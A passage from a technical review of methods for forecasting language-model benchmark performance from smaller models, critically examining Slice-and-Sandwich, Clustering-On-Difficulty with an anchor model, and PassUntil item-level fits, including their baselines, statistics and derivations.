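and a smaller penalty means better performance. Suppose a model raises p from 15% to 24% while a wrong option holds 40%. Its answer is wrong both times, so its accuracy on the item stays at zero, but the penalty falls from 0.72 to 0.58.

Unlike the ordinary Brier score, this one does not depend on how a model spreads the rest of its probability over the wrong options. Suppose two models both give the right option 30%. One divides the other 70% evenly among three wrong options, and the other puts all of it on a single wrong option. The first model gets the item right and the second gets it wrong, yet both have a penalty of 0.49. The same score can therefore correspond to different accuracies, which matters at the last step of the method.

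In the next step, the "slice", the forecaster sorts the items by their average score among the models below the cut point and divides them into three difficulty groups. When Wu and Lo plotted such groups against compute, they found that performance on hard items followed a U shape, falling as models grew and later recovering. Performance on easy items rose, fell, and then improved steadily. Below the emergence point the two trends roughly cancelled, so the benchmark average looked flat. The average began to climb when performance on the easy items began to rise for the second time.

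If that is right, a forecaster can see movement in the groups while the average shows none. The method tries to extend that movement past the cut point:

1. Fit a polynomial of degree 5 to the easy group's scores.
2. Fit a polynomial of degree 2 to the hard group's scores.
3. Average the two curves, leaving out the middle group. (Its scores lie between the other two, which is presumably the "sandwich".)
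4. Convert the result to accuracy with a linear map and a constant.

A quadratic has one turn, which suits a U shape. The easy group's curve has two turns, which a cubic can produce. A degree-5 polynomial can have up to four turns, more than the curve requires.

The final conversion assumes that a given gain in the continuous metric corresponds to the same gain in accuracy on both sides of the cut point. This is a strong assumption for an emergent ability, because the continuous metric may change for a long time before accuracy does. The constant shifts the whole forecast up or down, so it can correct the level but not the point where the curve turns upward.

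### Why would performance fall before it rises?

A forecast that extends a U-shaped curve is more credible if there is a reason for the U. For the hard items, Wu and Lo draw on *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* (2023), which studied eleven tasks on which larger models had done worse than smaller ones. It tested models of up to 540 billion parameters, trained on five times more compute than the earlier ones. Performance was U-shaped on six of the tasks, kept getting worse on four and improved throughout on one. The proposed explanation is that medium-sized models learn to do a distractor task, an easier task that resembles the real one, and only sufficiently large models learn to avoid it.

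Those U-shapes appeared in whole-task averages, without any sorting of items, so they are good evidence that performance can fall and recover, but they don't show that this happens on the hard third of MMLU. *Inverse Scaling*, the report on the original contest, concludes that such reversals make scaling trends a less reliable guide to larger models than people had thought. If a quadratic fitted to a falling curve has any upward curvature, it will always predict a recovery, but four of the eleven tasks had not recovered even at 540 billion parameters.

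*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* describes another way a U-shaped curve can arise. On a counting task, small models trained with different random seeds either succeeded or failed. As the models became wider, the average over all runs fell and then rose because the share of successful runs changed, while the runs that reached at least 50% accuracy improved steadily. A polynomial fitted to the average would describe the dip without capturing either the changing share of successful runs or the improvement among them.

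The penalty formula can also create a dip by itself. A model that gives each of four options 25% has an average penalty of 0.56. A larger model that still guesses at random, but puts 70% on its guess and 10% on each of the other options, has an average penalty of 0.63. Both get a quarter of the items right. If models become confident before they become accurate, their scores on this metric will fall and then recover without any loss of ability.

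### Results on each dataset

The two methods differ most clearly on MMLU, where Slice-and-Sandwich forecasts an upturn but the sigmoid misses the rise. That miss is expected from a sigmoid fitted to flat scores near 25%.

The comparison is much closer on arithmetic, where Wu and Lo themselves call the sigmoid's forecast "seemingly decent". A midpoint can't be estimated from flat scores, so the sigmoid was probably helped by a slight rise in the fitted models' scores, or its forecast was lucky. If the scores were already rising, the arithmetic test is a weaker test of forecasting from below the emergence point than the MMLU one.

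They give no separate verdict on Persian-QA, the Persian question-answering task, although they include it in the comparison. An appendix extends the analysis to a further BIG-Bench task, analogical similarity. (Readers who check it should know that the text there appears to swap the words "easy" and "hard" in places.)

These comparisons are all plots, with no reported error values. Readers can see that one curve turns upward and another doesn't, but they can't tell whether the method reduced the error by 3 points or 15, how far off its timing was, or whether a large gain on MMLU comes with a small loss elsewhere. The plots show that the method predicted the direction clearly better in one case and nearly tied in another, but the size of its effect wasn't measured.

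### How much depends on the degree-5 curve

Wu and Lo tested the method's robustness in several ways, and some of the results count against it. Some of the other polynomial degrees they tried failed, and the degree-5 fit broke down when they lowered the MMLU cut point from 1.5 to 1.3.

That change lowers the cut point by a factor of only 1.6 in compute, which is less than the step from Llama-2-7B to Llama-2-13B (a factor of about 1.9). If a forecaster's model series had stopped one model earlier, the forecast for the easy group would have been useless.

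High-degree polynomials generally behave like this. The table gives the standard error of the extrapolated curve for a hypothetical set of 30 models spread evenly over 2.5 orders of magnitude of compute. Each model's score scatters by 2 points around a true curve of the same degree as the fitted one.

| Distance beyond the largest fitted model | Degree 2 | Degree 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 factors of ten | 1.5 points | 8 points |
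| 0.5 factors of ten | 2 points | 23 points |
| 1 factor of ten | 3.5 points | 109 points |

Averaging the easy group's curve with the hard group's halves the easy curve's contribution to the error, but about 12 points still remain at half an order of magnitude. Removing the two largest of the 30 models while keeping the same target raises the degree-5 error from 23 points to 51. These errors assume ideal conditions, whereas the real curve is not a polynomial and must eventually level off below 100%.

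The failure at 1.3 probably also has a more specific cause. According to Wu and Lo, the average starts to climb when scores on the easy items turn upward again. A polynomial can continue that upturn only if the fitted models show some sign of it, and the models between 1.3 and 1.5 are the most likely to show it. The method may therefore work by detecting the start of the rise in a continuous metric before accuracy improves. That would still be useful as a short-range warning, but it would not predict a rise from models that show no sign of one.

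They also varied the number of groups, which affects how much of the benchmark the forecast uses. Averaging only the easiest and hardest groups leaves out a third of the items if there are three equal groups, and would leave out 80% if there were ten. More extreme groups may have more distinctive curves, but the forecast then depends on the omitted items behaving like the average of the two groups.

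Their simpler alternative, Hard-Lift, omits the degree-5 curve. It builds the forecast on the hard group and lifts it to the level of the whole benchmark. On arithmetic it does worse than the aggregate sigmoid, which shows that using difficulty groups isn't enough to beat a single curve, even on a dataset where the full method looks good.

### Which change produced the gain?

Slice-and-Sandwich differs from its baseline in three ways. It uses a continuous metric instead of accuracy, polynomials instead of a sigmoid, and difficulty groups instead of the average. Any of these differences could be responsible when it does better than the baseline.

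The missing control is an aggregate fit on the same continuous metric. A fuller set would change one thing at a time:

| Forecast | Score it fits | Curve | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate sigmoid (the baseline) | Accuracy | Sigmoid | All together |
| Missing control | Target-Conditioned Brier | Sigmoid | All together |
| Missing control | Target-Conditioned Brier | Polynomial, degree 5 | All together |
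| Slice-and-Sandwich | Target-Conditioned Brier | Polynomials, degrees 5 and 2 | Easy and hard groups |

Wu and Lo could fairly answer that they already know the average of the continuous metric on MMLU also stays flat and then rises sharply, so a sigmoid fitted to it might do no better than one fitted to accuracy. That is plausible for the first control but less clear for the second, because a degree-5 polynomial can turn upward on very slight evidence of a rise.

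For the second control, the algebra shows exactly what grouping could add. Write E₅ for the degree-5 fit to the easy group, and H₂ and H₅ for fits of degree 2 and degree 5 to the hard group. The combined forecast, before the conversion to accuracy, is

½(E₅ + H₂) = ½(E₅ + H₅) + ½(H₂ − H₅)

The first term on the right equals a single degree-5 polynomial fitted to the average of the two groups, by the least-squares identity. The second term, half the gap between a quadratic and a degree-5 extrapolation of the hard items, is therefore the whole effect of treating the groups differently. The only other difference from a plain aggregate polynomial is that the forecast excludes the middle group.

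In the example above, a degree-5 extrapolation is more than ten times as noisy as a quadratic one half an order of magnitude beyond the fitted data. Much of the second term could therefore be noise reduction, which is a real improvement, but a forecaster could also get it by fitting a lower-degree curve to the average. Grouping did have an advantage, because the separate plots suggested which degree to use for each group. A flat average could not have shown that one group needed a curve with two turns and the other only one.

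Wu and Lo have released their code, so another group could compute both missing controls without testing a single new model.

### A cut point chosen from the whole curve

Wu and Lo set the threshold by eye from the whole curve. The polynomial fits use no data from above the threshold, but the choice of threshold does, and it guarantees that each test curve begins to climb just after the last fitted model.

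A rule that ignores the scores and always predicts that the climb starts at the cut point would have nearly perfect timing on these datasets. A method whose curve turns upward soon after its last data point has the same advantage, and a degree-5 polynomial often turns sharply up or down near the end of its data. The sigmoid is at a disadvantage because it tends to stay flat after flat data.

This makes the failed fit at 1.3 more important than an ordinary robustness check. Of the study's tests, an earlier cut point comes closest to the position of a real forecaster, who doesn't know whether the ability will emerge in the next model. The failure shows that the success at 1.5 depended on stopping in a narrow range, which Wu and Lo could find only because the larger models already existed. However, one failure on one dataset can't show that the method is useless at the earlier cut point.

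### Sorting and fitting on the same models

The test uses the average scores of the models below the cut point both to decide which items count as easy and as the points for the curves. An item can end up in the easy group because it is easy, or because these models happen to do well on it.

The sorting problem described earlier came from chance in single answers, which repeated answers can fix. Here the score is a probability, so it contains little of that randomness. The problem instead comes from the models' own quirks, which persist however many times a question is repeated. One model's training text may have included the answer to an obscure history question, or the model may assign higher probability to certain wordings. Models of similar size may well share such quirks if they learn the same facts, or start choosing the same wrong options, at about the same stage.

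Deviations shared by models with similar compute can bend the groups' curves even if all the items are equally hard. Suppose models of every size give the right answer an average probability of 25%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across items. The deviations of two models have a correlation of 0.37 if their compute differs by half an order of magnitude, and 0.14 if it differs by a full order of magnitude. The forecaster sorts the items by their average probability across many models, spread evenly over 2.5 orders of magnitude of compute.

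If the deviations are normally distributed, model i's expected excess over 25% on the easy group is

s × C_i / V

Here s is how far the easy group's sorting average lies above 25%, about 6 points for the top third of items. C_i is the average covariance between model i's deviations and those of all the fitted models, and V is the variance of the sorting average. The excess is largest for the models that most resemble the rest. These tend to be in the middle of the size range, where a model has near neighbours on both sides instead of only one.

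| Model | All items | "Easy" third | "Hard" third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fitted | 25% | 28.8% | 21.2% |
| Middle of the range | 25% | 32.1% | 17.9% |
| Largest fitted | 25% | 28.8% | 21.2% |
| Half a factor of ten above the cut point | 25% | 26.4% | 23.6% |

The easy group's scores rise and then fall, while the hard group's do the opposite. The changes cancel exactly, so the average stays flat. The items are all alike, so differences between them did not produce this pattern.

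The resemblance to the published pattern is a concern, but it is only partial. Sorting cannot explain why the easy items later improve steadily, because its effect fades above the cut point and the groups' scores converge again. Sorting also doesn't necessarily produce a false forecast of emergence. In this example, the two distortions mostly cancel under Slice-and-Sandwich, and the forecast half an order of magnitude above the cut point is about 1.5 points too low. A different pattern of similarity among the models, such as a cluster of closely related ones just below the cut point, could bias the forecast upward instead.

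The size of the effect in the real data depends on the correlations between the 56 models, which someone could estimate from their item scores. A cleaner design would use some model families to sort the items and others to fit the curves. Splitting the models at random would help less, because closely related models would end up in both groups. Either split leaves less data for the fit, and the degree-5 curve already has barely enough.

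### What later work adds

The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* repeats Wu and Lo's finding that Slice-and-Sandwich outperforms sigmoid-based forecasts on MMLU, Persian-QA and arithmetic, so it shouldn't count as a second piece of evidence. The survey also notes that the method relies on retrospective data to identify both the difficulty levels and the thresholds, which may limit its predictive power on unseen tasks.

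Of the two kinds of retrospective data, the threshold is the more serious problem, because it can't be known until larger models have crossed it. A forecaster facing a new benchmark can sort its items using existing models, which has the problem of shared quirks but requires no knowledge of the future. But the forecaster would have to fit the polynomials to all the available models and take any upturn at face value, not knowing whether the rise is a factor of 1.6 away or a factor of 100.

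No independent replication seems to have been published as of October 2026, though one could easily exist in less visible work. The most informative replication would lower the cut point in small steps on each dataset and run the two missing controls at every step. It would also include benchmarks where the ability never emerges, to measure false alarms.

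## Clustering items to forecast a 70-billion-parameter model

Wu and Lo gave only plots, but Xu and colleagues at ByteDance's AI laboratory Seed report the error on every benchmark, with and without most parts of their method. The method, Clustering-On-Difficulty, groups items that improved together in smaller models, fits a curve to each cluster and converts the result into a score for the whole benchmark. Its forecasts for a 70-billion-parameter model on eight benchmarks had a mean error of 1.55 percentage points, compared with 3.10 for the best aggregate fit they tried. Most of that advantage, however, depends on an anchor model, an existing large model whose scores calibrate the last step of the forecast.

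### From pass rates to a benchmark score

The method starts with each small model's pass rate on each item. Each pass rate averages 300 answers, 100 each from the model, the checkpoint saved just before it and the one saved just after. An item's pass rates, listed from the smallest model to the largest, form its difficulty vector. Two items count as similar if their vectors are close together.

The appendix gives the vectors nine entries, but the study has only eight small models, and the ninth model is the 70B target. If the vectors included the target's pass rates, the clustering would have used the results the method was meant to forecast. The main text states that the forecaster knew only the eight smaller models, so the nine is more likely a mistake.

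The forecast has five steps:

1. Remove the items that every small model failed every time.
2. Cluster the rest with a modified version of mean-shift, an algorithm that looks for dense regions and needs no preset number of clusters. Items too far from the centre of their cluster go back into the pool, as do all items in clusters of fewer than ten. The algorithm then runs again on the pool until nothing changes, and whatever remains counts as outliers.
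3. Fit a curve to each cluster's average score.
4. Discard clusters whose curves show no usable trend and average the others, weighted by size. The surviving items are the "predictable subset".
5. Map the forecast for the predictable subset to a score for the full benchmark.

The curve in step 3 is

y(C) = g + (1 − g) · exp(−aC^(−b) − c)

where C is training compute and g is the floor. As compute grows, aC^(−b) shrinks to zero and the score approaches g + (1 − g)e^(−c), so c sets the ceiling. On a log-compute axis this is an S-shaped curve, but a lopsided one. It is steepest when it has covered 37% of its range, not half, and it approaches the ceiling slowly. The fit estimates four numbers per cluster from eight models.

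Step 4 keeps a cluster only if a > 1, b > 0.1 and c is between 0 and 1. These conditions are loose. A value of c just below 1 means a ceiling only 37% of the way from the floor to a perfect score, and a curve with b = 0.1 would need more than 13 factors of ten in compute to rise from 10% to 90% of its range. Even so, removing the outliers and the discarded clusters leaves a predictable subset with 94% of the items in MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), 77% of those in MATH (competition mathematics) and only 53% of those in BIG-Bench Hard.

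Step 5 accounts for the items missing from the predictable subset with a smooth increasing function that maps the subset's score to the full benchmark's score. Xu and colleagues fit this function to the pairs of scores from the small models and the anchor model, and require it to map 0% to 0% and 100% to 100%. The requirement at 100% is doubtful because step 4 discards clusters for having low ceilings. If some of the discarded items have wrong answer keys, a model could score 100% on the predictable subset but never on the full benchmark.

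### The theorem behind the clusters

The theoretical case for clustering rests on the gap described earlier. If L is a model's loss on the right answer to an item, the average of exp(−L) over many items is higher than exp(−L) at the average loss. A short derivation gives the size of the gap.

Let μ be the mean loss over the items, and write each item's loss as L = μ + ε, where ε averages zero and has variance σ². For small ε,

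exp(−L) = exp(−μ) · exp(−ε) ≈ exp(−μ) · (1 − ε + ε²/2)

Averaging over the items removes the ε term and turns ε² into σ², so

E[exp(−L)] ≈ exp(−μ) · (1 + σ²/2)

and the gap is about exp(−μ)σ²/2. In the theorem that Xu and colleagues state, the gap is σ²/2μ, with μ and σ² again the mean and variance of the losses. (In an earlier version it was σ²/μ.) A pair of items is enough to compare the two formulas:

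| Losses of the two items | True gap (points) | exp(−μ)σ²/2 | σ²/2μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 1.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 | 12.5 |
| 1.5 and 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 6.3 |
| 3.5 and 4.5 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 3.1 |

The published term is too large at every mean loss μ. Its ratio to the correct term is e^μ/μ, which is never below 2.7 and grows quickly for hard items. The proof uses the lemma that the arithmetic mean of positive numbers exceeds their geometric mean by roughly their variance divided by twice their mean. The lemma works well when applied to the pass rates instead of the losses. The middle pair has pass rates of 22.3% and 8.2%, for which the lemma gives a gap of 1.6 points, close to the true value.

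None of this changes the forecasts, because the fitted curve leaves out the correction, but it does mean that one should expect less from clustering. The gap that clusters are meant to shrink is smaller than the theorem implies, and a single curve can account for some of it. If the losses are normally distributed with the same spread at every level of compute, the average pass rate is exactly exp(−μ + σ²/2). Substituting μ = aC^(−b) + c gives the same curve as before, with c replaced by c − σ²/2. An aggregate fit of this form would then be exact even if items differed greatly, provided c is at least σ²/2. Clusters are needed when the spread of the losses changes with compute, as it would if the losses on some items fell faster than on others.

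### One target, eight benchmarks

For the main test, Xu and colleagues trained nine models with the same architecture and the same mix of training text. The smallest has 122 million parameters and used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. The largest model used to fit the forecast has 12 billion parameters and used 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP. The 70-billion-parameter target used 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, so the forecast extrapolates over a 27-fold increase in compute, or 1.4 orders of magnitude. Together, the eight smaller models used about 5% of the target's compute, and Xu and colleagues estimate that generating the repeated answers adds almost nothing to that.

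The eight benchmarks cover mathematics, reasoning, factual knowledge, programming and reading. The table gives the absolute error of each forecast for the 70B model, in percentage points.

| Forecast | Mean error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential curve on the benchmark score | 3.10 | 6.00 |
| Curve on the benchmark's average pass rate | 5.02 | 8.80 |
| Broken power law (several segments joined) | 5.17 | 13.05 |
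| Loss from compute, then score from loss | 5.29 | 9.39 |
| Clustering, without the map to the full benchmark | 2.24 | 5.26 |
| Clustering, full method with anchor | 1.55 | 2.68 |

The second baseline uses 100 answers per item but no clusters, so repeated sampling alone evidently didn't help, although its error is measured on the pass rate rather than the ordinary score. The fourth baseline follows *Scaling Laws for Predicting Downstream Performance in LLMs* (Chen et al., 2025), which had a less demanding aim. A variant of that paper's method forecast the performance of 3B and 7B models across different mixtures of training data to within 10% on most benchmarks.

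The baselines include neither a plain sigmoid in log compute, which is the usual aggregate fit, nor a "no change" forecast that repeats the 12B model's scores. They also omit a simple two-parameter law. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* reports that this law describes accuracy well when the ratio of training tokens to model parameters is fixed, and extrapolates it to training budgets up to 6.7 times larger. Xu's models were also trained at a nearly fixed ratio, so the law might have done well on them.

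Forecast error depends heavily on the choice of formula. When Xu and colleagues removed the floor g from their cluster curves, the error rose from 0.47 points to 11.65 on BIG-Bench Hard and from 1.39 to 4.32 on MMLU-Pro. Removing the ceiling parameter c raised both errors to about 4 points. These changes are larger than the difference between clustering and the best aggregate fit. The cleanest control would fit the same four-parameter curve, including the floor and ceiling, to the benchmark average. Xu and colleagues describe their best baseline as "exponential-based", so it is unclear how close it comes to this control.

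### What the anchor model contributes

The anchor is Qwen2-72B, an open-weight model from Alibaba with slightly more parameters than the target. Its scores are within 1 point of the target's on three of the eight benchmarks and more than 4 points away on only two, MATH and AGIEval (a collection of human examinations). Copying its scores as the forecast would have given a mean error of 2.62 points, lower than that of any of the four aggregate baselines.

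| Benchmark | Exponential, no anchor | Exponential, with anchor | Clustering, no anchor | Clustering, with anchor | Copying the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 4.00 | 0.56 | 3.10 | 2.68 | 0.08 |
| MATH | 3.86 | 5.75 | 3.99 | 0.79 | 5.06 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 1.59 |
| TriviaQA (factual knowledge) | 0.68 | 2.25 | 2.38 | 1.97 | 3.57 |
| MBPP (programming) | 1.75 | 2.82 | 1.59 | 2.42 | 3.60 |
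| AGIEval | 6.00 | 6.42 | 4.98 | 1.64 | 5.96 |
| DROP (reading) | 4.11 | 1.10 | 2.86 | 1.05 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.72 | 4.80 | 1.32 | 1.39 | 0.35 |
| Mean | 3.10 | 3.08 | 2.65 | 1.55 | 2.62 |

Without the anchor, the clustering method's mean error is 2.65 points. Item-level structure could explain only the drop from 3.10 to 2.65. The further drop to 1.55 comes from the anchor and makes up about 70% of the total improvement. Three quarters of the anchor's effect comes from MATH and AGIEval, and on MBPP it made the forecast worse.

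Without the anchor, the error is 2.65 points with the map and 2.24 without it. But the two versions also cluster the items differently (the one without a map uses K-means, an algorithm with a preset number of clusters), so the comparison doesn't establish that discarding unpredictable clusters and mapping back to the full benchmark does more harm than good when no anchor is available.

Xu and colleagues anticipated the objection that their method had extra information, so they gave the same anchor to two of the baselines. The exponential curve barely changed (3.08), and the broken power law improved from 5.17 to 3.60 but was still much less accurate than their method. They argue that the anchor does not belong on the compute curve, where the baselines put it, because a model trained on different text with a different architecture follows a different curve. Their own method uses the anchor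 only to estimate how the score on the predictable subset relates to the score on the whole benchmark, a relation they found to be much the same across model families.

The MATH result supports them. The anchor scores 5 points above the target on MATH, so a method that merely pulled the forecast towards the anchor should have forecast too high a score, but the clustering forecast is off by only 0.8 points. An earlier version of the study also supports them. Its mean error fell from 3.96 points to 1.59 with Qwen2-72B as the anchor, and to 1.63 with an in-house model trained on the same kind of text as the target. If the anchor worked by resembling the target in general, the in-house model should have done better.

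I think the argument is mostly right about how the method works, but the comparison still doesn't test clustering, because the baselines received the anchor in a form that suits them badly. One could instead fit a separate curve for each model family, with a shared ceiling, or use the anchor's scores only to choose between several fits. Nobody has tried either approach on this data.

Whether the anchor counts as leakage depends on who is forecasting. A company about to train a 70B model can fairly use one that another company has already released. A laboratory training the largest model in the world would have no such anchor and would have to rely on the part of the map between the small models' scores and the fixed point at 100%, where there are no data. The 2.65 figure is more relevant in that case.

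### Is there a gain without the anchor?

When neither forecast used an anchor, clustering had a smaller error than the exponential curve on five of the eight benchmarks, by 2.40 on MMLU-Pro, 1.25 on DROP, 1.02 on AGIEval, 0.90 on GSM8K and 0.16 on MBPP. The exponential curve had the smaller error on the other three, by 1.70 on TriviaQA, 0.33 on BIG-Bench Hard and 0.13 on MATH.

The eight differences have a mean of 0.45 points and a standard deviation of 1.23, so the standard error of the mean is 1.23/√8, or 0.44. Clustering has a lower error on five benchmarks and a higher error on three. A 95% interval for the mean runs from about −0.6 to 1.5 points, so the data are compatible with no gain and also with clustering removing nearly half of the exponential curve's error.

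For the version without a map, the mean difference is 0.86 points with a standard error of 0.77, and clustering again wins on five of the eight benchmarks. When both methods have the anchor, clustering wins on seven of the eight, though often by a small margin. Its gain of 1.53 points still has a large standard error, 0.90, because it comes almost entirely from MATH, AGIEval and MMLU-Pro.

These standard errors are too small because they treat the eight benchmarks as independent trials, when all of them share the same target model, series of small models and mix of training text. If the 70B run turned out a little better than its compute would suggest, its scores would probably be higher on most benchmarks, which would favour whichever method tends to forecast higher scores. A correlation of only 0.2 between the differences would raise the standard error from 0.44 to about 0.75. The effective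 sample size for judging whether clustering would also do better on another company's model is closer to one than to eight.

### Other algorithms, filters and targets

The figure of 1.55 points is for one clustering method. The table shows the full method's mean error with four alternatives.

| Clustering algorithm | Mean error (points) |
|---|---|
| Modified mean-shift (the published choice) | 1.55 |
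| Ordinary mean-shift | 2.51 |
| K-means with limits on distance and cluster size | 2.82 |
| Ordinary K-means | 3.06 |
| DBSCAN | 3.44 |

The DBSCAN value is the mean of its eight individual errors, because the paper's summary row gives a mean of 6.43 and a maximum of 4.36, and a mean can't exceed the maximum. The 6.43 appears to be the largest error on the predictable subset, placed in the wrong column. DBSCAN's poor result is unsurprising, since it joins neighbouring dense regions into long chains and its clusters can therefore contain very different items. Still, the method does worse than a single exponential curve when it uses DBSCAN, and about as well when it uses ordinary K-means.

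The K-means version with limits produces tighter clusters than the published method on seven of the eight benchmarks and equally tight clusters on the other. If the spread of difficulty within clusters were the main source of error, this version should forecast better, but its error is nearly twice as large. Xu and colleagues blame the search for the right number of clusters, which they find unstable. They may be right, but then tightness alone, the quantity their theorem is about, doesn't predict which clustering will forecast well.

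Removing the filter on cluster curves raises the mean error from 1.55 to 2.61 points. The error rises most on BIG-Bench Hard, from 0.47 to 5.33. It rises by a little under 2 points on TriviaQA and GSM8K, and falls on MATH, MBPP and MMLU-Pro. Dropping the condition on a or on b changes almost nothing. Tightening the condition on c from 1 to 0.5, which requires a ceiling at least 61% of the way up instead of 37%, raises the mean error to 2.21. The authors consider the method not overly sensitive to these thresholds, which seems true of a and b but less so of c.

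The headline mean error also rose between versions, from 1.36 points in the October 2025 abstract to 1.55 in the version published at ICLR 2026. Among other changes, the paper replaced the fourth-degree polynomial that maps the subset to the full benchmark with a spline, a curve made of joined cubic pieces. The 0.2-point difference is small, but it is almost half the paired gain without the anchor.

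Xu and colleagues also used the clusters from the ordinary models to forecast a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters (here 32 billion) for each token. Across seven benchmarks, the mean error was 3.11 points for clustering and 3.95 for the exponential curve. Clustering had the lower error on only three of the seven, and its lower mean depends on AGIEval, where its error was 0.57 points and the exponential curve's was 7.79. Without AGIEval, the exponential curve's mean error is about 0.2 points lower than clustering's. The forecast based on loss was more accurate than clustering on at least four of the seven benchmarks. The clusters seem to carry over to another architecture well enough to give usable forecasts, but this is weak evidence that they forecast better.

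In a further test, the models received extra training on selected high-quality text, with another trillion tokens for the 70B target. The clustering forecast of the target's new scores had a mean error of 2.18 points. This test has no baseline, but the published scores allow a rough comparison. The extra training raised the 70B model's scores by an average of 4.1 points, so a forecast of no change would have been wrong by that much on average. Clustering beats that forecast on six of the eight benchmarks. It does worse on TriviaQA, where it predicted 79.3%. The actual score was 80.7% before the extra training and 84.1% after it. The paper suggests that the new text was unevenly useful across subjects, which can't be seen in advance from small models.

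### What the test says about emergence

A low error on a 70B model doesn't by itself show that the method can predict an ability before it appears, because the item-level curves forecast only items on which small models had already made progress. The method deliberately leaves out items that no small model ever solved, then discards clusters whose performance has barely begun to rise.

The items left out still count towards the benchmark score, and the map estimates their contribution. Suppose the forecast is 60% for the predictable items on MATH, which make up 77% of the benchmark. Those items would contribute 46 points to the full score and the others could add between zero and 23, so the full score could be between 46% and 69%. The small models can narrow this range only if the relation between their subset scores and full scores continues at higher scores. It may not continue if accuracy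 on some of the omitted items begins to rise between the 12B model and the 70B model.

An anchor model solves this problem because it has already passed the point in question. Xu and colleagues report that many of the hardest MATH questions, on which the 12B model scored near zero, lie outside the predictable subset. MATH is also one of the two benchmarks where the anchor helped most. It reduced the clustering error from 3.99 points, slightly worse than the exponential curve's 3.86, to 0.79. Most likely, Qwen2-72B's results showed how many of the hard questions a model at that level solves. That information is useful, but it came from a large model and not from the items' behaviour in small ones.

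A more direct test, probably possible with existing data, would compare the 70B model's score on the items that no small model ever solved with the score that the method implies for them. If the version without an anchor predicted that score roughly correctly, it would be evidence that the relation between easier and harder items carries information about emergence. A mean error over whole benchmarks can't show this, because the items that were already improving dominate it.

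Xu and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness. For a target of about 10 billion parameters, the models available for clustering would have at most about 2 billion, and many items would be at the floor or just leaving it. They report that the difficulty vectors then contain too little information to produce good clusters, and that methods which extrapolate each item separately, such as PassUntil, tend to be more reliable. They add that forecasts matter most for much larger models, which is reasonable for developers. But the dispute over whether emergence can be predicted concerns cases much more like a 10B target with 2B proxies than like their main test.

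## Item response curves and single-item fits

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced PassUntil in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* and used it to forecast the performance of a model with 2.4 billion parameters. Xu and colleagues consider PassUntil more reliable than clustering for small targets.

### Measuring success rates near zero

A single-item curve needs a success rate for every model on every item, and on a hard item a small model might succeed once in 10,000 attempts. With a modest fixed number of attempts, most of these rates would come out as zero. PassUntil instead generates answers until r of them are correct and estimates the success rate as r/K, where K is the total number of answers generated. Hu and colleagues set r to 1 or 2 and stop after about 100,000 answers.

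They apply the method only to tasks that models can't pass by guessing, because the noise in guessed answers can hide small models' progress. Multiple choice has a further complication, because scores also depend on the probability that models give to the wrong options. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) attribute the unpredictability of multiple-choice scores to this dependence.

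The estimate r/K is the maximum likelihood estimate, but it is biased upwards. With r = 1 and a true success rate p, its expected value is

p ln(1/p) / (1 − p)

For a true rate of 1%, the expected estimate is 4.7% with r = 1 and 1.9% with r = 2. Averaging over items doesn't remove the bias, because it has the same sign on every item. The bias also shrinks relative to the true rate as models improve, so with r = 1 a hundredfold gain, from 0.1% to 10%, looks like a 37-fold gain. This affects both the small models and the target, so it gives neither kind of fit an obvious advantage, but the "real" scores in the test may be well above the model's true accuracy. For r of 2 or more, using (r − 1)/(K − 1) would avoid the bias. Another remedy is to fit a beta distribution to all the problems together, as Kazdan and colleagues do, since this allows a different number of attempts on each problem.

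The curve that Hu and colleagues fit comes from the loss. A model's probability of writing a correct answer is the product of its probabilities for the successive tokens, and each of those is exp(−loss). Suppose that the loss on token i falls towards zero as c_i S^(−α), where S is the number of parameters and α is the same for every token. The success rate is then

exp(−cS^(−α))

with c the sum of the c_i. Taking logarithms twice turns this into a straight line, ln(−ln(success rate)) = ln c − α ln S, which has only two numbers to estimate. It is the curve that Xu's group later fitted to clusters, with parameters in place of compute and without a floor or an adjustable ceiling.

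### One curve or one per item

Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters, one on code and the other on a mixture of code and general text. They used the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters to forecast the performance of the largest. Each model saw up to 20 tokens per parameter, so compute grew with the square of model size, and the forecast extrapolated by only 0.4 orders of magnitude in compute.

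The task-level fit applies this line to the aggregate, while the item-level fit gives each item its own c and α. The tasks were HumanEval, which tests writing short Python functions, and two from BIG-Bench, one on dates and one on naming films from emoji. Errors in the table are relative to the actual score.

| | HumanEval, code series | HumanEval, mixed series | Date Understanding | Emoji Movie |
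|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual score | 5.990% | 4.279% | 0.346% | 0.261% |
| Task-level forecast | 6.550% | 5.191% | 0.377% | 0.238% |
| Task-level error | +9% | +21% | +9% | −9% |
| Item-level forecast | 5.987% | 4.402% | 0.352% | 0.311% |
| Item-level error | −0.05% | +3% | +2% | +19% |

Separate curves cut the mean relative error from 12% to 6% and did better in three of the four tests. They did worse on Emoji Movie, the task researchers usually cite as an example of emergence.

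The abstract reports the first of these results as a deviation of "merely 0.05%", which is 0.05% of a 6% score, or 0.003 percentage points. Measuring a 6% success rate that precisely would take tens of millions of answers, but PassUntil stops after one or two successes per problem, so the agreement must be partly luck. The 3% and 2% errors are a better guide to how accurately the method predicts this far ahead.

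The item-level fit also uses loss, while the task-level fit does not. The small models succeed on many hard items too rarely to fit a curve. For those items, Hu and colleagues predict the 2.4B model's loss on the correct answer and convert it to a success rate, using the relation between loss and success on easier items. An item-level fit without loss and a task-level fit with loss would show how much of the improvement comes from splitting the benchmark into items.

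All the actual scores are below 6%, so the test covers only the bottom of the curve. On Emoji Movie, even a forecast of zero would have a level error of about a quarter of a point. The experiment does show that success rates of around 1 in 100,000 are measurable and can improve steadily where an ordinary evaluation would record only zeros. This is good evidence that small models' results contain some information about a later rise, at least on tasks with a floor of zero.

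### When the average bends

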